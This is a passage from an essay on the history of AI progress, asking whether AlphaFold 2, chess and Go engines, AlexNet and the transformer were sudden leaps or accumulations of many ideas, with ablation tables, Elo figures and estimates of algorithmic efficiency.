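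AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a table, with one row per sequence and one column per position in the chain. It also keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of positions. If the search finds relatives with known shapes, it uses those shapes as starting information. AlphaFold 2's network works on the sequences themselves, whereas earlier programs first reduced them to statistics about pairs of positions.

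A part of the network called the Evoformer then updates both tables in 48 successive blocks. Two columns that change together are evidence that the positions they represent are close, so the network uses the first table to improve the second. The second table also guides which columns the network compares. The updates use attention, a technique in which the network learns which pieces of information should influence which others.

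The pair table also has to describe a shape that can exist. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A can't be more than 11 from C. The Evoformer updates the entry for each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that the pair belongs to. This makes such rules easy to learn, though the Evoformer doesn't enforce them directly.

The structure module turns the result into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them over eight rounds. It lets the chain break temporarily so that distant parts can shift at the same time. Its form of attention is designed so that rotating the whole protein doesn't affect the result. The program then feeds its answer back to the start and repeats the process up to three times, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling.

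DeepMind trained all these parts together, using the error in the final shape to correct every stage. In the first AlphaFold, the network predicted distances and a separate procedure reconciled them into a shape, so the network never learned from mistakes in the final shape. The team also used a trained version of AlphaFold 2 to predict about 350,000 unknown shapes, then trained a new network on a mixture of the high-confidence predictions and real measurements.

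AlphaFold2 combines many ideas rather than one that could be stated in a sentence or two. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi estimates that AlphaFold2 contains the equivalent of "six or seven solid ML papers". Most of the ideas concern how information should flow between the parts of the system, so they are hard to judge separately.

### What happened when DeepMind removed parts

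Jumper and colleagues tested versions of AlphaFold 2 with parts removed and concluded that many mechanisms contribute to its accuracy. The table combines their results with AlQuraishi's reading of their charts.

| Removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Special attention in the structure module | Almost none |
| Recycling | Almost none |
| Both of these | A considerable loss |
| One of the two kinds of triangle update | A small loss |
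| One large sequence database (BFD) | 0.4 GDT points |
| Another (MGnify) | 0.7 points |
| Both databases | 6.1 points |
| Final clean-up using physics | None |

The structure module's attention had attracted a lot of interest before the paper came out, and AlQuraishi was shocked that removing it made so little difference. But recycling and this attention both refine a rough shape, so either can largely make up for the loss of the other. The two databases overlap in the same way.

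Even removing both databases lowered AlphaFold 2's average score by only about a quarter of the 23.9 points it had gained over its predecessor across all targets. Scores for most proteins hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences and improves little beyond 100.

Co-evolution is therefore the best candidate for a single insight behind AlphaFold 2. Outeiral describes the program's ability to exploit co-evolution as the fundamental breakthrough, and without related sequences it would probably lose much of its accuracy on natural proteins. But its rivals in 2020 also used co-evolution, so the idea can't explain why AlphaFold 2 did so much better.

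The network also learned other things. Proteins that engineers design from scratch have no evolutionary history, yet AlphaFold 2 predicts their shapes well enough that designers use it to weed out failures. Outeiral's explanation is that designed proteins have unusually simple shapes, so the program can find a plausible one with little help, using what it has learned about which shapes are stable.

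### Team, data and computing power

AlQuraishi had expected this level of accuracy only in the late 2020s. He credited DeepMind's lead mostly to the particular people on its team, and then to the way they worked. They were experienced professionals who stayed for years and all worked on the same problem, while university groups constantly lose students and reward individual work. DeepMind's AlphaFold paper has 18 joint first authors. AlQuraishi had a competing program, so he had no obvious reason to flatter DeepMind, but he was writing before its method was public.

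After reading the method, he gave the ideas more credit. He estimated that universities would have needed at least five or six years to reach the same point. That lead is long, but shorter than the ten years that define a leap.

Data were essential but can't explain DeepMind's lead. Its team helped build and then released BFD, a database of 2.2 billion protein sequences that several other teams used at CASP. All the teams could also learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held around 140,000 measured structures in 2018.

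The final training run wasn't especially expensive either. It used 128 cores of Google's specialised chips for about 11 days, which Outeiral estimates would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices. AlQuraishi had expected DeepMind to have relied on brute force, but found that careful software had made it unnecessary. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) associates each tenfold increase in computing power with 6.7 more GDT points. At that rate, AlphaFold 2's gain on the hardest targets would have taken more than ten thousand times as much computing power.

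But the cost of one training run doesn't include the cost of testing the designs that the team abandoned. AlQuraishi thought the first AlphaFold's simple ideas would probably have gone undiscovered if DeepMind hadn't had the staff and computers to test so many alternatives. Computing power may have mattered more for finding the design than for running it.

Other researchers could copy the design once they knew its outline. RoseTTAFold, a program with a similar structure, appeared before DeepMind had published its method. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2 are changing structural biology* groups it with AlphaFold 2 and its open-source reimplementation, OpenFold, because all three update the sequence table and the pair table together. The shared design therefore matters more than any detail specific to DeepMind's version, but it still combines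 more than one idea.

### Since AlphaFold 2

A second jump of the same size is now almost impossible, because a median score of 92.4 leaves less than eight points to gain. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues report in *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* that for every target in the 2024 contest, at least one team found the right overall shape. They call the problem nearly solved for single domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins. Programs still have trouble with irregular regions and with proteins that change shape when they bind to others.

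The best candidate for another leap is in predicting complexes, groups of molecules bound together. According to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*, the success rate for protein complexes rose from 31% in 2020 to 90% in 2022. That would be a leap if the rate had been rising by less than about five percentage points a year before then.

The improvement came largely from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes. Within days of AlphaFold 2's release, users found they could predict the structures of protein pairs by entering both sequences with a large gap between them. The network could already use co-evolution between two proteins as well as within one, so the gain in 2022 was mostly a delayed effect of the 2020 design.

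AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to drugs. Outeiral considers it a real but much smaller advance. He points to evidence that it memorises examples from its training data and sometimes places atoms where they would collide. Isomorphic Labs, the company that develops AlphaFold's successors, has raised more than $2 billion, but Outeiral still sees only marginal improvement. He argues that co-evolution has become the limit, since it works best for proteins whose relatives were in the network's training data.

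Open models have followed quickly. Tamarind Bio's list of the programs it offers, *Structure Prediction*, includes Boltz-2 and Chai-1, which are reproductions of AlphaFold 3, as well as OpenFold3 and ESMFold2. The 2026 contest, CASP17, accepted predictions until the end of August, and CASP scheduled its conference for December. The targets included 50 proteins and protein complexes and 35 made of RNA, which shows how far the field has moved on from single proteins.

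### A leap, but not from a single idea

AlphaFold 2 counts as a leap compared with progress over the previous two decades, but not compared with progress in the few years just before it. The longer period is the better baseline because the recent trend was short and already included the start of the same change in methods. The case for calling the first AlphaFold a leap is weaker, because the runner-up made about half as much progress in the same two years.

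AlphaFold 2's leap in 2020 came from a combination of advances. The program depends on co-evolution, an idea that can be stated in one sentence, but researchers had proposed that idea 26 years earlier, and by 2016 it had raised the best score on the hardest targets only to about 40. Raising the score to 87 took better networks, more sequences and a team that could make many new ideas work together.

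## Chess and Go programs: tree search, self-play and learned evaluation

Before it entered CASP, DeepMind surprised Go players with AlphaGo, which in October 2015 became the first program to beat a professional at the full game without a handicap. Two years later, DeepMind used a descendant of AlphaGo to play chess. The new methods put Go programs roughly a decade ahead of their earlier trend, but chess programs only a year or two ahead.

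### The Elo rating

The Elo rating measures a player's strength from the results of games. Only differences between ratings matter. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, for example from 28 wins and 72 draws in 100 games. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%.

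The best chess programs have gained Elo rating points at a nearly constant rate for decades. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), from Princeton's CITP, uses this to argue that exponential improvements in computers and algorithms can produce less than exponential improvements in performance. Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Both descriptions fit, because every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A jump measured in years of usual progress is the same size under either description.

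### Alpha-beta pruning

A chess program looks ahead by trying its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. These possibilities form a tree. The program scores the positions at the ends of the branches, for example by counting each side's pieces, and works backwards, assuming both players choose their best moves. To show how quickly the computation grows, Thompson and colleagues use the example of a game that offers ten moves at every turn. Looking four turns ahead takes 10,000 evaluations, and looking six ahead takes a million.

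Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that can't affect the decision. Suppose the program has found that moving its knight leads to an equal position. It then tries a bishop move, and the first reply it examines wins the program's queen for nothing. The program can reject the bishop move without looking at the other replies, because one strong reply is enough to make the move bad. If the program always examines the best moves first, alpha-beta pruning reduces the million evaluations to about 2,000 and still finds the same move.

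The idea can be stated in one sentence, and its gain is scale-dependent because the saving grows with the depth of the search. It may well have been a leap, but researchers had worked it out by the early 1960s, when chess programs were too few and too weak to form a trend to compare it with.

### Fifty points a year

Grace found that the best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over the four decades to 2013. Thompson and colleagues, who covered 1957 to 2019, found an average of 37.6. At 50 points a year, a leap would require a sudden gain of at least 500 points, or ten years of progress, which is enough to score 95% against the previous best program.

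The main record of chess programs' strength comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which has rated programs since 1984 by playing them against each other. In the SSDF data from 1984 to 2018, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. The best program on the Swedish list didn't pass Kasparov's rating of 2,851 until 2006, so if Deep Blue played at about his level, it was nine years ahead of programs on ordinary computers. But much of that lead came from 480 special-purpose chess chips, which let Deep Blue examine 200 million positions a second, so the lead was not mainly due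 to better algorithms.

The largest jump on the list came in 2008 and equaled four years of normal progress (another AI Impacts page gives the date as 2007 and the size as just over five years). At 50 points a year, a four-year jump on top of a year's normal progress is about 250 points. A new version of Rybka took the lead at the same time as the SSDF moved to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. That leaves about 130 points for Rybka, or less than three years of progress. Grace notes that two other rating lists also jumped when the new Rybka appeared, without any change of hardware, so part of the gain came from the program itself.

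People in computer chess often credit open-source engines with speeding up progress. Robert Houdart, who wrote the leading program of 2013, said it would have been much weaker without ideas from two of them, Stockfish and IPPOLIT. Grace looked for a general burst of progress but found that ratings had stayed flat after 2008. Sharing code may have helped more later. Stockfish gained 379 rating points on one independent list between 2013 and 2021, or 47 a year, which is almost exactly the old trend.

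### AlphaZero and NNUE

Until 2017 the best chess engines scored positions using rules that programmers had written and tuned. AlphaZero learned to score them by playing millions of games against itself, starting with only the rules of chess. Its neural network judged positions well but was slow to run, so AlphaZero examined far fewer positions per second than Stockfish.

In DeepMind's first match, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish 8 and drew 72, a lead of 100 Elo points. Critics complained that Stockfish had too little memory and an unusual time limit. DeepMind then ran a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to those of a real tournament, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six, a lead of 52 Elo points. The two programs still ran on different kinds of hardware, so neither figure measures the difference in algorithms alone.

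Stockfish then adopted a different form of learned evaluation, the efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), which Yu Nasu invented in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. An NNUE is small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program can adjust most of the previous calculation instead of starting again. Stockfish's developers added NNUE to their existing alpha-beta search in 2020 and measured a gain of roughly 80 to 100 points.

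| Step | Gain (Elo points) | Years of progress at 50 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka, without the faster computers (2008) | about 130 | 2.6 |
| AlphaZero, first match (2017) | 100 | 2.0 |
| AlphaZero, second match (2018) | 52 | 1.0 |
| NNUE in Stockfish (2020) | 80–100 | 1.6–2.0 |

None of these steps comes close to a leap. The NNUE figure probably overstates the gain, because Stockfish's developers measure progress by playing new versions against old ones, which exaggerates differences. Stockfish had also kept improving without a neural network. Version 11, from early 2020, was about 150 points stronger than version 8, which AlphaZero had beaten.

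### Old engines on new computers

Grace roughly estimated that hardware was responsible for about half of the progress in chess. Thompson and colleagues attribute much more of it to hardware. In their data, a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with 242 more Elo points, and differences in computing power explain 88% of the variation in ratings. The programs' computing power grew by 38% a year, which by this relationship would account for 34 of the 37.6 Elo points gained each year.

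But software improved over the same decades, so a correlation doesn't show whether a program from 2010 beats one from 1990 because it examines more positions or because it judges them better. Researchers can find out by running experiments that vary the engine and the computer separately.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated how well Stockfish 8 would play on older computers. Hippke limited the number of positions the engine could examine in 10,000 matches, then worked out which past computers could have examined that many. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. Hippke concluded that better algorithms were equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The estimate ignores the small memories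 of old machines, which might have slowed the engine.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) describes the reverse experiment, in which an old engine runs on a newer computer. It compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old engine needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the new one, which is an improvement of 54% a year, including the gain from NNUE. A good home computer became about eight times faster over the same period, which alone gave Stockfish 3 another 189 points.

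Those 189 points are half of the 379-point gain between the two versions on the independent rating list, but only 30% of the 631-point gain in Stockfish's tests against itself. Hardware was therefore responsible for 30–50% of the gain, depending on the list. This is close to Grace's estimate and well below the share implied by the correlation. Hippke tested only fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

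Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, argues that even a test on fixed hardware can mislead, because programmers design each engine for the computers of its time. A new engine may beat an old one on a modern machine partly because nobody designed the old engine to search so deeply. He proposed two matches to measure this effect. The first would find how little computing power a new engine needs to beat an old engine on the old engine's original hardware. The second would find how much computing power the old engine needs to beat the new one on modern hardware. If the new engine needed a hundredth as much computing power as its opponent in the first match, and the old engine needed 10,000 times as much in the second, then a factor of 100 would be improvement at the old task and the remaining factor of 100 would be adaptation to bigger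 computers.

Nobody seems to have completed both matches with an engine from the 1990s. Hippke ran Stockfish against Rebel 6, a leading program of that decade, overnight. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which made it impossible to measure how much better it was. Hippke's earlier results do suggest that adaptation matters. Stockfish 8's advantage shrank on the slowest machines, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s processor.

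### Go before and after 2006

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Go positions are also much harder to score, because no simple count gives a rough idea of who is winning, as counting pieces does in chess. Alpha-beta search therefore worked badly in Go. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006.

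Monte Carlo tree search avoids the need for a scoring rule. To judge a position, the program plays many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counts how many it wins. It also uses the results so far to decide which moves to explore next. A common rule picks the move with the highest value of

$$\frac{w}{n}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where the program has won *w* of the *n* simulated games that began with that move, *N* is the total number of simulated games, and *c* sets how strongly it favours moves it has rarely tried. Suppose *c* is 1, move A has won 60 games out of 100, and move B has won five out of ten. A scores 0.82 and B scores 1.19, so the program tries B next. B has a worse record, but ten games are too few to rule it out. As the results accumulate, the program spends more and more of its time on the best moves.

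Bernd Brügmann used random games to choose Go moves in 1993, but the efficient tree search dates from 2006. In *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, Gian-Carlo Pascutto describes progress before then as "a snail's pace" and says that afterwards, for the first time, Go programs got stronger with better hardware. In tests that Grace cites, doubling the number of simulated games added around 100 Elo points, though each further doubling added less.

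In Go, a difference of one rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places at the start. Amateurs start at about 30 kyu, improve to 1 kyu, and then move up from 1 dan. At the end of 1997, a leading program called Handtalk played at about 6 kyu, judging by three games against strong young players. By 2012 the best programs had reached 4 or 5 dan, nine or ten ranks higher.

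Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, with no obvious break in 2006. Pascutto's description suggests a much sharper change. Both could be right if programs stagnated for a few years and then caught up. If programs gained 0.4 ranks a year from 1997 to 2006, they would have gained about six more by 2012. That equals 16 years of progress at the old rate in six years, just enough to count as a leap. If they had already been gaining two-thirds of a rank a year, there was no jump. The records from before 2006 are too poor to decide between these rates. Grace notes that few programs of that time played in human tournaments. In one series of challenge matches, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't improve during another three-year period.

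Even if the larger estimate is right, the progress was fast but spread over six years, rather than sudden. Programmers spent those years improving the simulated games and the rules for choosing moves. In a 2008 test, a simple program called FatMan had to simulate 16 times as many games as MoGo, one of the best programs of the day, to play equally well. Monte Carlo tree search is a single insight, but the first programs to use it were much weaker than the ones it eventually made possible.

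### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two kinds of neural network. DeepMind trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, and the search used its predictions to focus on promising moves and ignore most of the others. DeepMind also trained a value network, on games AlphaGo had played against itself, to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a simulated game.

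DeepMind published ratings for versions of AlphaGo without some of these parts. All of them ran on one machine.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Full AlphaGo | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without simulated games | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Without either network | 1,457 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

The strongest rival in DeepMind's tests, Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929, so AlphaGo's lead was 961 points. Removing the policy network eliminated 85% of that lead, removing the simulated games 74%, and removing the value network 49%. These losses add up to far more than 100% because the parts depended on each other. The policy network comes closest to a single insight, but without search it played worse than Crazy Stone.

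AlphaGo also ran on far more hardware than earlier programs. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. DeepMind measured how much the hardware mattered in its own tests, treating 230 Elo points as equal to one handicap stone.

| Hardware | AlphaGo's rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|
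| One machine with one GPU | about 2,200 | about 1 stone |
| One machine with eight GPUs | 2,890 | 4.2 stones |
| Many machines with 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 5.3 stones |

At Grace's rate of one stone a year, the AlphaGo of October 2015 was therefore about five years ahead with its full hardware, about four on one large machine, and only about one with a single GPU. None of these is a leap. (Thompson and colleagues put the trend at 84 Elo points a year, but they use European ratings, in which a rank is worth about 100 points, so their rate is also a little under one stone a year.)

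Its lead over other new programs was smaller still. Programmers had begun adding deep neural networks to Go programs in late 2014. By January 2016, Facebook's Darkforest had reached 5 dan, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo kept improving quickly after its first professional match. The version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 had a rating of 3,739. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, reached 5,185. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

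AlphaGo Zero was 14 stones stronger than Crazy Stone, which is about 14 years of progress at the earlier rate of roughly one stone a year. If Crazy Stone represents the state of the art in 2015, subtracting the two years that passed leaves a jump of about 12 years. But programs had already reached roughly that level in 2012, and counting from then reduces the jump to nine years. Both figures are probably too high, because DeepMind rated its strongest versions mostly by playing them against each other, which tends to exaggerate differences, and because AlphaGo Zero ran on specialised chips that earlier programs didn't have.

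AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and no longer simulated games to the end. World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) describes its algorithmic breakthrough as combining the policy and value networks into one. In DeepMind's tests, this change added about 600 Elo points, and a better network design, borrowed from image recognition, added about another 600. Neither change accounts for most of the improvement since 2015. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better but played worse than the one trained only by self-play.

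Search remained essential. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program but well above Crazy Stone. According to a comment on Christiano's post, a later program, KataGo, plays at 5 dan on a single processor core while examining only one simulated line per move, which older programs couldn't match even on large clusters. But training such a network on old hardware would have been infeasible, so this advance also depended on faster computers.

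DeepMind didn't publish a similar breakdown of AlphaZero's strength at chess. It tested the finished program with less thinking time and from different opening positions, which shows how robust the result was but not which ideas produced it. AI Impacts also mentions a claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with one system. It hasn't investigated this and questions whether enough people cared about that measure to have worked on improving it.

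### Why the two games differed

DeepMind's work on chess and Go is close to a controlled comparison. The same company, with the same budget and nearly the same algorithm, moved chess forward by a year or two and Go by about a decade. The difference must come mostly from the games and from the programs that already existed.

Alpha-beta search suited chess, so programmers could turn each new generation of processors into stronger play and spend decades tuning the details, which left little for a new method to add. Chess may also have a lower ceiling than Go. Strong chess engines draw most of their games against each other, which limits how far ahead even a perfect player could get on the Elo scale, whereas draws are almost impossible under most Go rules.

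Go had also attracted less effort. Grace found that individuals, pairs and university groups had written most Go programs, while around 20 people worked on AlphaGo. Facebook and the Japanese company Dwango also began to fund Go programs at about this time. When a large company enters a neglected field, it can make several years' worth of improvements at once, which looks like a sudden discovery from outside. Money probably explains much of AlphaGo's rapid progress, since DeepMind could afford to develop the networks, training method and hardware together. It can't explain the earlier progress after 2006, which came from small teams with a better method.

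### Engines today

Players can now get superhuman advice without a company's data centre from Stockfish and KataGo, free programs that combine search with learned evaluation. In July 2021 Stockfish 14 had a rating of 3,745 on a list for fast games, compared with a human record of 2,882 (the two scales match only roughly). Further progress in chess is hard to measure because the best engines rarely lose, so organisers of engine tournaments make them start from unbalanced positions.

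Computer chess has had no leap since reliable ratings began. Its largest software gains equaled two or three years of progress. Alpha-beta pruning is the idea most likely to have been a leap, but it came too early to measure.

Go is a borderline case of a single idea producing a leap. Monte Carlo tree search was a single insight, but its benefits arrived over about six years. The AlphaGo programs gained roughly a decade on the earlier trend between 2015 and 2017, which may just qualify as a leap. That gain came from tree search, learned evaluation, self-play and better network designs, along with a large increase in computing power.

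## Neural networks and language models: AlexNet, the transformer and scale

AlphaGo's neural networks came out of a surge of interest that began in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by giving it examples and repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that its answers improve. Bigger networks with more training usually score higher, so a new record may be due only to more computing power.

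To isolate the effect of better methods, researchers fix a score and measure how much computation a network needs in training to reach it. They measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. If one design needs 10¹⁸ FLOP and a later design needs 10¹⁷ for the same score, the later one is ten times as efficient, whichever chips it runs on.

### AlexNet

In the annual ImageNet contest, programs labelled photographs. Every team in 2010 and 2011 got at least 25% of the images wrong. In 2012 AlexNet got only 16.4% wrong, while every other team still got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that this gain did not amount to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. However, the contest had only run twice before, which is too few times to measure that rate precisely. If the best score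 had been improving by less than about 0.9 percentage points a year, AlexNet's gain of about nine points would have amounted to more than ten years of progress.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across a whole picture, so it can recognize a pattern it learned in one corner when that pattern appears in another. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained such a network to read handwritten digits in 1989. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) finds a "striking resemblance" between AlexNet and LeCun's later network LeNet, and lists two critical additions, dropout and ReLU. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any one part. ReLU is a simple rule for passing signals between layers that makes large networks easier to train.

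AlexNet also needed far more examples than earlier researchers had used. Fei-Fei Li's group released the ImageNet dataset in 2009, after colleagues had doubted for years that so many pictures would help. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li recalled, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. AlexNet combined a 23-year-old central idea with two new training tricks, a new dataset and faster processors.

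### Image recognition after AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known networks until each matched the accuracy of an AlexNet they had trained themselves. The computation needed to do this fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Hardware improved by a factor of about 11 over the same period.

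| Network | Year | Efficiency compared with AlexNet | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11× | 2.6× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21× | 1.9× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25× | 1.2× |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44× | 1.8× |

None of these steps is close to a leap. Even GoogLeNet's gain equals less than three years of progress at 68% a year. Hernandez and Brown credit the total to several ideas but didn't test each one separately. The largest single gain they cite comes from batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between layers during training. Batch normalization cut the computing power needed to match another network by a factor of 14, or about five years of progress.

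These figures exclude AlexNet's own contribution because the measurement starts from its score. Hernandez and Brown think an advance that makes a new ability possible may cut the computing power needed by a factor of a hundred or more, compared with enlarging the previous system. A hundredfold gain would equal nine years of progress at the post-AlexNet rate, but nobody trained an earlier system with a hundred times as much computing power to test whether AlexNet's gain was that large.

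The measured rate also depends on the training method and the target score. Hernandez and Brown found that reducing the size of the training adjustments smoothly, rather than in sudden steps, often made newer networks look two to four times more efficient. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculate that the estimated pace can vary about tenfold between easy and hard target scores. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more computing power, but may never reach a hard one. Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated that the computing power needed halved every nine months, with a plausible range of four to 25 months.

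### The transformer

A language model predicts the next word (or piece of a word) in a text. Researchers score it by its loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that typically gives the right word a 5% chance has a loss of 3.0, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.3. No model can reach a loss of zero, because human writing isn't completely predictable.

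Before 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, mostly long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and has a memory of fixed size, so it must discard some information before processing later words that may depend on it. A transformer keeps a record for every word and uses attention, the technique later built into AlphaFold 2, to calculate how much each word should influence the others.

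Take the sentence "The dog chased the ball until it was tired." When a transformer processes "it", it gives each earlier word a score *s* and converts the scores into weights:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

If "dog" scores 3, "ball" scores 1 and the other words score so low that they hardly count, the weights are 88% and 12%, and the network mixes information from the two words in those proportions. During training it can do this for every word at once, which suits GPUs much better than processing them one at a time.

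Translation researchers had added attention to recurrent networks about three years before *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer in 2017. The paper's main idea was to drop the recurrent part and rely on attention instead. The transformer also ran several attention operations in parallel and used shortcut connections between layers, a technique from image recognition.

The size of the transformer's gain on translation depends on which older system we compare it with. Hernandez and Brown calculate that a transformer needed 61 times less computing power to match the score of a 2014 system, an LSTM without attention, but only nine times less to match Google's 2016 system, an LSTM with attention. Much of the 61-fold gain therefore came before the transformer.

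In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which loss depends on the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the date. They estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They also estimate that the transformer reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2 (plausibly 3.3 to 46), equal to nearly two years of progress.

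Extending this rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain between any two models in their data. They also tested whether progress sped up at some point. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but other cut-off years showed little difference, so they saw no strong evidence of a drastic change.

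Their formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can distort the result in either direction. If laboratories with better methods use less data, the formula understates the effect of data and overstates the effect of time. If they use more data, the reverse is true. In controlled experiments, data matter about nine times as much as the formula implies, so the true rate of algorithmic progress could be nine times lower. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways.

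### Gains that grow with computing power

As with clause learning in SAT solving, the gain from some methods for training networks depends on scale. Suppose two methods each need one unit of computing power to reach a 16% error rate. To halve the error, method A needs 100 times as much, and method B needs only ten times as much.

| | 16% error | 8% error | 4% error | 2% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
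| Method A | 1 unit | 100 units | 10,000 units | 1,000,000 units |
| Method B | 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |

Method B has no advantage over method A at 16% error, but it needs only a thousandth of the computing power to reach 2%. Suppose everyone switches to B, has no further ideas, and buys ten times as much computing power each year. Anyone who compares each year's best network with method A will conclude that algorithms improve tenfold every year.

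Gundlach and colleagues argue that something like this happened with language models. They began with the ablations on a small transformer described in the opening section. The largest single gain, a factor of 1.87 in efficiency, came from normalizing signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. A better training procedure, AdamW, gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and a newer rule for passing signals between layers gave 1.17. They also built a "retro" transformer without four of the improvements that followed the original 2017 design. Because the separate gains overlap, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one.

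These small gains come nowhere near 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether any of them grow with scale. They trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20 or 30 million. For each type, they fitted the curve

$$L-1.9=A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. A larger α means that the avoidable loss falls faster as computing power grows. It was 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for retro ones and 0.067 for LSTMs.

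The small difference between those numbers has a large effect on the computing power needed. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much computing power with a modern transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extending the curves to the scale of notable models in 2017 makes it about 77 times as efficient. The two kinds of transformer have nearly parallel curves, so the later improvements save about the same proportion of computing power at any scale.

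The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with more computing power to use most of it to make their models bigger. A developer with 100 times as much computing power who followed their rule would make the model about 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that both should grow at the same rate, so each should be ten times larger. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge as models get larger.

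Gundlach and colleagues then extended all these curves to about 10²² FLOP, which the trend for notable models had reached by 2023, though the most advanced models that year used more. The shares below are logarithmic, like those for the CPLEX releases.

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
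| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

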